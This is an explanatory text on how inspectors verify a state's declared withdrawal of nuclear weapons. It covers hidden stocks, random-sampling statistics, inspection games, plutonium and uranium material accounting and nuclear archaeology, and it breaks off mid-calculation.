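# Verifying a declared withdrawal of weapons or capabilities when only part of the stock can be seen

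## What does an inspector need to know when a state says its weapons are gone?

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party has kept an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London research centre, gives this definition and lists three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting an honest party show that it is honest. Verification is harder when the agreement concerns a withdrawal, in which a state, an armed group or a company takes a weapon or capability out of service by moving, storing, destroying or deleting it. Inspectors then have to judge something that is no longer there, and often they saw only part of the original stock. Much of the theory was developed for nuclear weapons, so a nuclear example is the easiest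 place to begin.

### A declaration of 200 weapons

Suppose a state declares that it has 200 nuclear weapons and says where they are. This opening statement is its baseline declaration. The state then removes 150 of the weapons while inspectors count them, and says that 50 remain. The inspectors visit the remaining sites and count 50 more, which brings their total to the declared 200.

They would get 200 whether or not the state had told the truth. A working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation, showed why in *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014), by splitting a state's true stock into two parts:

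true stock = declared weapons + undeclared weapons

Suppose a state declares 200 weapons and removes 150 of them while inspectors watch. If U is the number of weapons it left out of the declaration, the state has 200 + U weapons before the removal and 50 + U afterwards. The inspectors learn nothing about U, because they would see the same removal whatever its value. If U is zero, the state has given up three quarters of its arsenal. If U is 100, it started with 300 weapons, has given up half, and still holds 150, three times what it admits.

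Watching the 150 leave is still worthwhile. As NTI's group pointed out, a state may one day disclose its hidden weapons, either by choice or because other governments force it to, and inspectors will then already have a sound figure for the rest.

In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba, but Cuba refused to let anyone inspect its territory, and the United States watched from the air and the sea as ships came and went. *Evidence of absence* (2018), a study by Podvig, Snyder and Wan for the UN disarmament institute, recounts that the Americans missed nearly one hundred short-range nuclear weapons that stayed behind after the missiles had left. President Kennedy had asked only for the removal of "offensive" weapons, which both sides took to mean weapons able to reach the United States, so leaving the short-range weapons behind did not contradict the deal. The Soviet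 Union later shipped those weapons home too, without any verification.

The subtraction in the example also relies on the fact that a weapon which leaves is no longer where it was. This isn't true of artefacts that people can easily copy without using up the original, because a copy can stay behind. Examples include software, pathogen cultures and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model).

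### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors need to know whether a declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if everything in it is accurate, so that the 200 items are real weapons of the declared types in the declared places. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that should be declared, so that U is zero.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness because every entry in the declaration has a location, and an inspector can go there and look. Checking completeness means searching the state's whole territory and perhaps places beyond it. Finding a single hidden weapon would disprove the claim, but inspectors can't prove it by finding empty buildings, however many they search. NTI's group noted that many nuclear facilities are small and hard to find, particularly in a large country, although some secret work gives off radiation, gases or electronic signals.

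The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, used to concentrate its inspections on declared material at declared sites. After undeclared material and activities turned up in some of the states under inspection, the agency began a programme in 1993 to improve its checks on whether declarations were complete. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) states that the agency offers "credible assurances" and that absolute assurance is impossible. Even the agency's most favourable conclusion about a country rests on having found no indication of undeclared material, which is weaker than establishing that there is none.

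Opinions differ on how well the agency finds undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calls its record "spotty". NTI's group was more encouraged, citing the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants in Iran, which the agency and its member states' intelligence services exposed despite Iranian secrecy. Both judgements may be fair, because the discovered sites show that hiding is risky but not what share of hidden sites inspectors have found.

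Completeness also depends on what the agreement requires a state to declare. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Its limits and counts excluded warheads in storage, shorter-range tactical weapons and retired weapons, as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out. The two caps total 3,100, about a quarter of the 12,187 warheads that Euronews (2026) reported worldwide at the start of 2026. A government could therefore submit a complete and accurate declaration under the treaty and still own a large arsenal that no foreign inspector had counted. The treaty now has no successor, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*, an account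 of a report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

### Four ways the claim can fail

"Fifty remain" can be false for four separate reasons. Let F be the number of fakes among the 150 items that left, R the number of real weapons that left and came back, and M the number of new weapons the state has made in secret. The true stock after the removal is then:

50 + U + F + R + M

A state may ship out fakes and keep the real weapons. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes a version of this, in which dummy fuel assemblies replace missing ones. Measuring each item before it leaves could expose a fake, but a detailed measurement of a warhead reveals its design, which no nuclear state will allow. Engineers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which sit between the detector and the inspector and pass on only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Inspectors must then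 trust the barrier, and in 2014 NTI's group reported that no inspecting party had yet managed to authenticate such a system after using it on a classified item.

*Items never declared* are U again. If the state leaves a cache off its initial list but otherwise complies fully, every later check of the declared weapons will come out clean.

An inspector needs to know whether withdrawn weapons have stayed away, because a state can remove a weapon and bring it back within days. Inspectors guard against this with tags and continuity of knowledge. A tag is a unique, hard-to-forge identifier fixed to each declared item. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits showing that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors verified it. One facility can also lend material to another for the length of an inspection so that inspectors count it twice. This is called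 borrowing, and the IAEA counters it by inspecting several facilities at the same time.

A state that declared everything honestly can later decide to build new weapons. It then needs fissile material, and inspectors measure that risk in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. NTI's group doubted that tracking warheads alone, however elaborately, could give high confidence that no secret production line exists, so it wanted controls on fissile material as well.

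Evidence against one of these failures may be no evidence against another. A perfect tag stops a returned weapon from passing as a different one, but it does nothing about a weapon that was never tagged. When a government announces that inspectors have "verified" a withdrawal, it helps to ask which of the four failures they checked for.

### How fast a withdrawal can be undone

Withdrawals also differ in how long they would take to reverse. Most nuclear weapons are kept off their launchers in peacetime anyway, so a withdrawal that only commits a state to keeping bombs in the base storage vault may change very little. Moving them to a distant depot is a stronger step, but a convoy could still bring them back. Podvig and colleagues say Russia appears to do this with its shorter-range weapons, keeping them in a few central stores from which troops can quickly return them to operational bases.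 If the state also removes the vaults at the base, it can no longer keep weapons there for long, although an aircraft carrying nuclear bombs could still land there in an emergency.

Reversing the conversion of a delivery system takes longer. Between 2007 and 2011 the United States altered its B-1B bombers so they could carry only conventional arms. To restore a nuclear role, an air force has to modify the aircraft, train the crews and certify the system again.

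Destruction sounds final, but dismantling a warhead means taking it apart, and its owner may keep the pieces in reserve or build them into another warhead. What matters most is what happens to the metal. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal components for a bomb:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
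| Oxides, other compounds and scrap containing them | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the factories exist, staff have rehearsed the process and the non-nuclear parts are ready. They leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, a state that dismantles 150 warheads and keeps the metal could be much closer to rebuilding them than one that has diluted its uranium for reactor fuel.

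Podvig and colleagues accept that none of the removal steps they studied is truly irreversible, but they see some benefit in this, because a government that knows it could rearm may be willing to disarm sooner. This political argument is reasonable, but inspectors still have to watch for a reversal.

### Where the information comes from

Inspectors work from five main sources.

- **Declarations** tell them what the state claims and give them something to test. Some researchers would have states submit these in the form of a cryptographic commitment, a short code, published now, that fixes the content of a hidden document so that its owner cannot alter it later. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed such a system for tracking individual warheads. It can expose a changed story, but a false entry committed on the first day stays false.
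- **Site visits** let inspectors count and measure for themselves, either at declared places or, where an agreement permits a challenge inspection, at a place the state did not declare.
- **National technical means**, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, allow it to watch another state without asking permission, though Perry and Zhukov caution that satellite images show movement without distinguishing nuclear from conventional weapons.
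- **Records** of production, transport and destruction let inspectors calculate what ought to exist and compare it with what they measure, the gap between the two being the inventory difference.
- **Informants**, from defectors to retired engineers, can point to places that nobody would otherwise think of searching, and they can also lie or misunderstand what they saw.

Governments have rarely brought all of this to bear on a withdrawal. In a 2018 study, Podvig and colleagues reviewed the main cases, including the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe, Russia's removal of warheads from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and the American withdrawal from South Korea. They concluded that nobody had "fully and directly verified" the removal of the nuclear weapons in any of these cases. Either inspectors confirmed that missiles or launchers had gone and inferred that the warheads had gone with them,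 or governments relied on circumstantial evidence and on announcements after the fact. The study treats the withdrawals as real reductions, but no past case offers a tested procedure for the 200-weapon problem.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone eventually has to accept or reject the declaration, and either decision can be a mistake. Accepting a false declaration leaves other states exposed and gives the violator what UNIDIR and VERTIC call a "clean bill of health". Rejecting a true one punishes a state that kept its promise and may discourage other states from complying.

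One of the American withdrawals shows how hard it can be to tell a record-keeping error from a hidden stock. In 1991 US officials stated how many warheads existed for the Lance, a short-range missile, but according to Podvig and colleagues, the United States later claimed to have destroyed more than that. Either a clerical error or a stock left off the first list would produce that mismatch. Large organisations keep imperfect records, so an inspector who treats every mismatch as cheating will accuse honest states, but ignoring them all would mean missing real violations.

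The IAEA starts by assuming that no material is missing, and it can then make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, means concluding that material is missing when it is not. The agency usually sets the probability of this at around 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate. A type II error means failing to notice a real loss. The detection probability is one minus the probability of a type II error: the chance that an inspection finds at least one violation if a violation of a given size exists. With the same evidence, lowering one risk raises the other, so inspectors need more or better measurements to reduce both.

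Inspectors can quantify their confidence in checks of the declared weapons because they can draw a random sample from a list, but they have no list of undeclared weapons to sample. NTI's group thought it impossible to quantify how much confidence even the full set of verification measures can provide.

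## How much can inspectors learn from checking a random sample?

If a state declares 200 nuclear weapons and ten of them are dummies, measuring all 200 would expose the dummies. But treaties and budgets usually limit how many items inspectors can measure, so they pick some at random from the list. In the simplest version, which statisticians call attributes sampling, every item is either plainly good or plainly bad. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, compare this to telling boys from girls in a row of children. The inspector never raises a false alarm by mistaking a good item for a bad one.

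### Counting the ways to miss

Let N be the number of items on the list, d the number of false ones and n the number that inspectors check. They can choose n items out of N in C(N, n) different ways. In C(N − d, n) of those ways, every item they choose is genuine. A random draw makes all the choices equally likely, so:

chance of missing every false item = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

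Suppose the inspecting side will accept a 10 per cent chance, called β, of missing all ten dummies. The chance of missing them all is 10.1 per cent with 40 checks and 9.5 per cent with 41, so inspectors need 41.

A rougher formula gives n directly. The sample covers a share n/N of the list, so any one dummy escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the dummies escaped independently of one another, all d would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives:

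n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For N = 200, d = 10 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 41.1, which inspectors round up to 42. The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed because it treats the dummies' chances of escaping the sample as independent. In fact, each dummy that escapes takes one of the unsampled places, which makes the others slightly less likely to escape. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case that matters for IAEA inspections.

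The number of checks rises steeply as the number of dummies falls:

| Dummies among 200 items | Checks needed, rough formula | Checks needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 21 |
| 10 | 42 | 41 |
| 5 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 137 | 137 |
| 1 | 180 | 180 |

If the list contains a single dummy, the chance of catching it equals the share of items that inspectors check, so 90 per cent confidence requires checking 90 per cent of the list. To be certain of catching at least one of d dummies in a list of N items, inspectors must check N − d + 1 items, because the first N − d could all be genuine. For a list of 200, that means 191 checks if there are ten dummies and all 200 if there is one.

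Someone therefore has to decide how much cheating matters before anyone can say whether 42 checks are enough. For nuclear material, a statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) calculates how many items a thief would have to empty by dividing the amount inspectors want to detect by the average amount in each item. In one example, there are 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder (uranium and plutonium oxides), each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty about 21 of them to collect 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors must check 48 containers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

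This assumes that all the containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) tests that assumption by modelling an operator who takes a significant quantity from as few containers as possible. If the fullest containers in the example held 0.5 kg each, the operator would need only 16 of them, and the rough formula would give 62 checks instead of 48.

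Sampling works less well for whole weapons than for powder, because even one missing warhead may be unacceptable. A government that takes this view sets d = 1 and must check nearly every weapon.

Sampling seems to require far fewer checks when the rule tolerates a percentage of bad items instead of a fixed number. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculated tables for the US Department of Energy's rules, which for the most sensitive material require 95 per cent confidence that at least 97 per cent of the items are good. A stock of 100 items needs 63 checks, and a stock of 15,000 needs only 99. But the tolerated 3 per cent amounts to three items in the smaller stock and 450 in the larger one. An arsenal described as "97 per cent verified" could therefore contain many dummies.

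### Instruments that miss

So far a check has always recognised a false item. Suppose it does so only with probability κ, and let f = n/N be the share of items checked. Inspectors then catch a given false item only if they both pick it and recognise it, which happens with probability κf. For small samples:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − κf)^d

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applied random sampling to a search for warheads hidden in orbit. The 1967 treaty forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification clause. Huber's proposed inspection satellites would approach another satellite, fire a beam of high-energy photons at it and look for the neutrons that come back if the beam splits uranium or plutonium nuclei. The test case was 7,852 satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation.

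In Huber's simulations, one inspection recognises a warhead 90 per cent of the time. If inspectors visit a random tenth of the satellites and five carry warheads, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)^5 = 0.376

Huber gives this as 37 per cent. The same campaign would have a 9 per cent chance of finding a lone warhead and a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50.

For small samples, only the product κf matters, where κ is the instrument's chance of detecting a warhead and f is the fraction of satellites checked. Checking 10 per cent of the satellites with this instrument is as good as checking 9 per cent with a perfect one, so inspectors can make up for weaker equipment with more visits, or for fewer visits with better equipment. But even if they visited every satellite once, they would still miss a single warhead one time in ten because of the instrument's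 limit.

The number of inspection satellites needed also falls more slowly than the sample size, because some orbits contain few targets or are slow to reach. With Huber's slower type, which flies alongside its targets, inspecting the whole constellation within five years takes 69 satellites, while inspecting a tenth of it takes about 17, roughly a quarter as many. All these results come from simulation. The design depends on a laser that has not yet been qualified for flight, and the inspected party would have to cooperate, since a satellite could easily steer away.

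### When the inspected party chooses where to cheat

Inspectors may be looking for something that a state has deliberately put where they are least likely to look, whereas a factory that samples its own products is looking for accidental defects. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to separate inspection games from quality control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, had already warned that the inspected side might tamper with the population from which the inspectors draw their sample.

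If all 200 items look alike and the inspectors draw at random after the state has fixed its list, their chance of detecting a false item is the same whichever ten the state falsifies. The state must also be unable to move a real weapon into a position the inspectors have drawn before they arrive, which tags and seals can help prevent.

Real stocks come in groups, however, and a state might try to spread a theft thinly across them. The IAEA's manual gives the example of a uranium fuel plant with seven groups of items, where inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. They set the sample size for each group as if the whole amount had been taken from that group. Suppose the state takes 400 kg from one group, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. The inspectors' chances of missing the loss in each group are 45, 14 and 81 per cent. The state escapes detection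 only if they miss all three losses, and the chance of that is the product, 4.9 per cent, just under the 5 per cent allowed.

This works for any split. If the state takes a share s of the total from a group, its chance of escaping detection there is about β^s. The shares add up to one, so multiplying these probabilities gives roughly β, its chance of escaping detection in every group. The manual also treats the problem as a contest in which the state picks the best place to steal and the inspectors prepare for that. The resulting sample sizes are almost the same, such as 479 checks in one group instead of 470.

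The state can also exploit the timing of inspections. In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The state can count the visits as they happen, and it cheats at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. The smallest case, with two periods and one visit, needs only a few lines of algebra.

The inspector scores +1 if a visit catches the state cheating, −1 if the state cheats undetected, and 0 if it never cheats. The state's score is the opposite. If the inspector always comes in period 1, the state cheats in period 2, and vice versa. Either fixed plan gives the inspector −1, so the inspector has to be unpredictable.

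Suppose the inspector comes in period 1 and the state is behaving. No visits remain, so the state cheats in period 2 and the score is −1. If the inspector stays away and the state behaves, the visit is certain to come in period 2, so the state goes on behaving and the score is 0. The inspector's scores are therefore:

| | State complies in period 1 | State cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
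| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in period 1. If the state complies in that period, the inspector's average score is −p. If the state cheats, it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The inspector should choose p so that the state can't gain by preferring one to the other:

−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3

Let q be the probability that the state cheats in period 1. The inspector's average score is 2q − 1 if it visits and −q if it waits. The state makes these equal by choosing q = 1/3. When both sides play this way, the inspector's average score is −1/3.

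The inspector catches the state cheating one time in nine. The state cheats without being caught four times in nine and does not cheat in the other four. This is still a poor result for the inspector, but it is much better than the −1 from either fixed plan. The improvement comes entirely from choosing the date at random.

More visits help, though each adds a little less than the one before. For m visits in n periods, von Stengel's formula for this game gives an average score of:

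−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Over twelve months, the inspector scores −0.85 with one visit, −0.55 with three and −0.18 with six. Von Stengel also proved that the inspector's best plan is the same whether or not the inspector would learn of cheating in periods without a visit. This makes the result more useful in practice, because an inspector normally does not know what happened in those periods.

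### How much detection is enough to deter?

Dresher's game assumes that the state will cheat whenever the odds favour it, and gives it nothing for staying honest. For Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the ideal inspection scheme persuades the inspected party to obey the rules in the first place. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when this happens in a simple case. Let g be what the state gains from undetected cheating and c what it loses if caught, both compared with complying. Cheating brings an average return of βg − (1 − β)c, which is negative when:

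detection probability > g / (g + c)

To deter cheating, inspectors need a detection probability above one half if the gain from undetected cheating equals the penalty for being caught, and above 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty.

Huber suggests that a 37 per cent risk of discovery "may be fully sufficient to deter" a state from deploying five warheads. Under Avenhaus's condition, that risk is sufficient only if getting caught would hurt the state at least 1.7 times as much as success would help it. Deploying a single warhead carries a 9 per cent risk, so the penalty would have to be about ten times the gain. Some governments may fear exposure that much, but whether they do is a political judgement that better detectors can't settle.

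The threshold also complicates dividing inspection effort between states. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) studied this problem with the IAEA in mind. Suppose an agency can achieve a 60 per cent detection probability in one country or 30 per cent in each of two, and each country would comply if its detection probability were above 50 per cent. An even split looks fair but would deter neither country.

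Inspectors can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and sticking to them, while keeping the dates secret. In von Stengel's version, a state that believes the announcement complies as long as the inspector has visits left. The inspector benefits from this compliance because the agreement has failed once a violation occurs, even if the violator is caught.

Some states would comply without any inspections, and others would cheat whatever the risk. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) had the inspecting side assign a probability to each of these types and to a third, the state that inspections can deter. If the deterrable type is likely enough, the inspecting side should design its checks to deter. Otherwise, it should weigh the evidence together with its prior beliefs about its partner.

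### Items that are not on the list

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior belief with new evidence. Here it gives the probability that a state is cheating after an inspection has found nothing:

P(cheating | clean) = P(cheating) × P(clean | cheating) / P(clean)

Suppose that before the inspection, analysts put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent. The inspectors then check enough items to have only a 10 per cent chance of missing a cheat (β = 0.1), and find nothing wrong. Among 1,000 states in this position, 200 cheat and 800 are honest. All 800 honest states pass, along with 20 of the cheats. The probability that a state with a clean result is cheating is therefore 20/820, or 2.4 per cent, which looks like a very good result for 42 checks.

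That calculation assumes that all the cheating involves items on the list, the only items inspectors can sample. Suppose that half of the 200 cheats have declared only genuine weapons and keep others in an undeclared bunker. All 100 of them pass, as do ten of the other 100. The probability of cheating after a clean result is now 110/910, or 12 per cent.

Checking more items barely changes the probability that a state that passes is cheating. If the inspectors examined all 200 declared weapons with perfect instruments, they would catch every state that had falsified its list, but the 100 with hidden bunkers would still pass. The probability would then be 100/900, or 11 per cent, which is one percentage point lower for nearly five times as much work.

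| Share of cheating that is off the list | Probability of cheating after a clean sample (β = 0.1) | After a perfect check of every declared item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 0% |
| A quarter | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Half | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Three quarters | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

The inspected state can partly control which row applies. If it expects inspectors to sample its declaration, it has good reason to make the declaration accurate and hide the surplus elsewhere. If every cheating state does this, the inspectors end with the same 20 per cent they started with. They have to look for hidden weapons in other ways, such as checking production records or searching for undeclared sites.

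The 20 per cent and the share of cheating that is off the list are both judgements, and they can affect the answer more than the inspection does. Huber started by assuming that every number of warheads was equally likely, from none to one in each of the 7,852 satellites. On that assumption, if a 10 per cent sample finds no warheads, the probability that there are five or fewer is only 43 per cent. An analyst who started with a 20 per cent chance of exactly five warheads and an 80 per cent chance of none would conclude from the same sample that the chance of five was 13.5 per cent and the chance of none was 86.5 per cent.

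Satellites are easier to list than bunkers because outsiders can track them. Huber took the targets from a public catalogue rather than a declaration by SpaceX, but excluded 1,832 Starlink satellites whose altitude or inclination was changing, assuming they were travelling to or from their stations. Inspectors sampling from this list would have missed a warhead aboard any of those satellites.

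## Can production records and physical traces reveal what is missing?

Inspectors can't draw a random sample from weapons they don't know about. But every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state can make these only in reactors and enrichment plants. If inspectors can work out how much a state has ever produced, they can ask it to account for the full amount. Any shortfall would point to a hidden stock, even if inspectors didn't know where it was.

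### Balancing the books

Material accounting starts with everything a state has produced or acquired and subtracts everything that has left the stock since:

expected stock = production and receipts − documented use, losses and transfers

inventory difference = measured stock − expected stock

The United States has published this calculation for its plutonium. These figures, in tonnes, come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012):

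| | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced and acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used in war and tests | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Lost to decay and reactor operation | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| Sent abroad or to US industry | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Expected stock** | **102.3** | **97.8** |
| Measured stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| **Inventory difference** | **−2.8** | **−2.4** |

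In 1994 the US government held 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied. That is only 2.5 per cent of what it had produced and acquired, but it equals 350 significant quantities. The gap later shrank by 0.4 tonnes because workers closing old plants at Rocky Flats, Colorado, and Hanford, Washington, recovered plutonium.

Much of the rest was probably buried as waste. Between 1954 and 1970, Rocky Flats recorded about 333 kg of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial. A later study estimated the true amount at about 1,101 kg, higher than recorded because instruments at the time measured waste drums poorly. Counting the additional 769 kg as waste would reduce the unexplained total to about 1.6 tonnes.

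Production losses are a plausible explanation for missing material, but a cheating state could offer it too. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, points out that a state can report its production honestly and still hide material by exaggerating its losses. Inspectors therefore have to check the waste as well as the reactors.

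Britain's records are off in the other direction. The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) traced plutonium into and out of the country's weapons factory. Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes and sent away or used up 13.61, which should have left 3.22. The actual stockpile was 3.51 tonnes, 0.29 tonnes more than expected.

A surplus can hide a loss. The government was confident of its stockpile figure, so the older records must have missed at least 0.29 tonnes of receipts or overstated removals by that much. If they had missed 0.5 tonnes of receipts, 0.21 tonnes could have disappeared and the books would still show the same surplus. The ONR's *Nuclear Materials Balance*, a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, cautions against treating an apparent gain as newly found material or an apparent loss as a real one, because every measurement has some error.

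States can also forge records. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, described how a state might hide plutonium by claiming that a reactor still held its first load of fuel, or hide highly enriched uranium by claiming that an enrichment plant had used the same uranium feed and enrichment work to make reactor fuel. People who knew a facility well could invent a consistent history. Inspectors can test the age of paper and ink, look for suspiciously steady output, and compare the logs with old satellite images or electricity use. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) warned that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

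### What reactor graphite records

Fetter proposed looking inside the production plants for evidence that a forger could not alter. This field is now called nuclear archaeology.

Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons. Many production reactors surround their fuel with graphite, which slows the neutrons and usually stays in place for the reactor's whole life. The graphite contains traces of other elements, such as titanium, that also absorb neutrons. When titanium-48 absorbs a neutron, it becomes titanium-49, so the ratio of the two isotopes changes as the reactor runs.

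Let Φ be the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area at some point in the graphite, and σ a measure of how readily titanium-48 absorbs them. At low exposures:

titanium-49 / titanium-48 now ≈ natural ratio + σΦ

Inspectors can measure the ratio in a small sample, and physicists already know the natural ratio and σ, so the only unknown is the exposure Φ. The amount of titanium cancels out, so the graphite's purity doesn't matter. Both isotopes are stable, so radioactive decay doesn't change the ratio. Inspectors take samples from several places and use a computer model of the reactor to convert the exposures into lifetime plutonium output.

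Fetter expected the method to be accurate to about 10 per cent. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, reported standard errors below 2 per cent for graphite reactors whose design is well known. These researchers work at the US laboratory that developed the method, but the method has also had a full-scale trial on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales.

Even a 2 per cent uncertainty can amount to a lot of plutonium. The nine graphite reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tonnes, and the National Academies put the uncertainty at about 1.5 tonnes, or 190 significant quantities. That assumes all nine estimates err in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each reactor had made the same amount, the errors would partly cancel and the total uncertainty would be a third as large, about 0.5 tonnes. The actual uncertainty probably lies between the two,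 because a flaw in the nuclear data or the computer model would affect all nine estimates.

The method also cannot show whether a reactor used its spare neutrons to make plutonium or tritium, another weapons ingredient, because it only counts neutrons. Fetter saw this as a problem mainly for reactors that use heavy water in place of graphite. These reactors also lack a large block of permanent material to sample, although Wood and colleagues list a successful first test on a heavy-water reactor in 2012, using metal parts of the core.

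### Why enriched uranium is harder

An enrichment plant has no graphite block that preserves a record of past production. It splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, called the tails. In an example from the National Academies, a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons. It produces 4 kg of highly enriched uranium, which contains 3.6 kg of the uranium-235, and 996 kg of tails, which contain the other 3.5 kg.

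Inspectors can in principle measure the uranium-235 in the tails and subtract it from the amount in the feed to estimate how much went into the weapons material. But nearly half of the uranium-235 is in the tails, so a small percentage error in measuring them causes an error of similar size in the estimate. If the tails are 0.36 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.35, each tonne holds another 0.1 kg, and the estimate for the weapons material falls by almost 3 per cent.

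Measuring the depleted uranium would also be a huge job. The United States stored about 500,000 tonnes of it in some 60,000 cylinders when the National Academies wrote. It came from making reactor fuel as well as weapons material, and some depleted uranium had already been used in tank armour and ammunition.

Fetter suggested sorting the cylinders by their ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234, which should be 10 to 12 per cent higher in tails from weapons production. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, and making weapons material removes slightly more of it from the tails than making reactor fuel does. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors would need to know where the uranium came from.

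Wood and colleagues found that methods for reconstructing past uranium enrichment were still immature in 2014, and outside estimates of Russia's stocks are correspondingly less certain for highly enriched uranium than for plutonium. They put its weapons-grade plutonium at 128 tonnes, give or take 8, and its highly enriched uranium at 737 tonnes, give or take 120. The uncertainty about the uranium exceeded all the highly enriched uranium ever produced outside Russia and the United States.

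### Combining waste, records and measurements

Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste that inspectors can compare with the declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and showed the product to inspectors. As Göttsche recounts, plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of that plutonium but only about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium traces in the waste. These percentages should have matched if the product and waste came from a single batch. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more than it had declared, but could not reconstruct the full history.

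Göttsche, Figueroa and Frank have tested in simulation whether a richer analysis could do better. They imagined a state that admits to running a reactor ten years ago to make plutonium poorly suited to weapons, but hides a run 30 years ago that made plutonium better suited to them. Waste from both runs sits in one tank. The inspectors measure five isotopes in it, each to within 5 per cent. Some of these decay, which helps to date the waste, while the stable ones preserve information about how long the fuel was in the reactor.

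The computer then tries thousands of possible histories, calculates the waste each would leave, and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that match the measurements. It recovered the age of both runs, how heavily each had used its fuel, and the proportions in which their waste had mixed. When the team also gave it the state's account of the declared run, the uncertainty about the hidden run fell by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, so a truthful declaration of one activity can help to expose others that a state has concealed.

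This was an easy case because the model assumed exactly two runs in a reactor of known design and treated the declared part of the history as true. A real weapons programme may have mixed waste from dozens of runs. Göttsche expected the methods to need at least another decade of development, though parts of the approach are already in use. The United States held joint exercises with Canada in 2021 and with Britain in 2022. The exercise with Britain was meant to take graphite samples from a shut-down reactor.

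### How much could a state hide in the error?

Each of these estimates has a margin of error, and a state might try to hide material inside it. The National Academies showed that a margin of 2 tonnes does not mean a state can safely hide 2 tonnes.

In their example, a state owns 100 tonnes of material and leaves h tonnes out of its declaration. The inspectors' own estimate is right on average, with a 95 per cent range of ±2 tonnes. For a normal distribution, that range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, so one standard deviation is 2/1.96, or 1.02 tonnes.

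The inspectors object if the declared amount, 100 − h, falls more than 2 tonnes below their estimate. The state escapes if the estimate comes out at 102 − h or less. The true value is 100, so that limit is 2 − h tonnes above the average, and:

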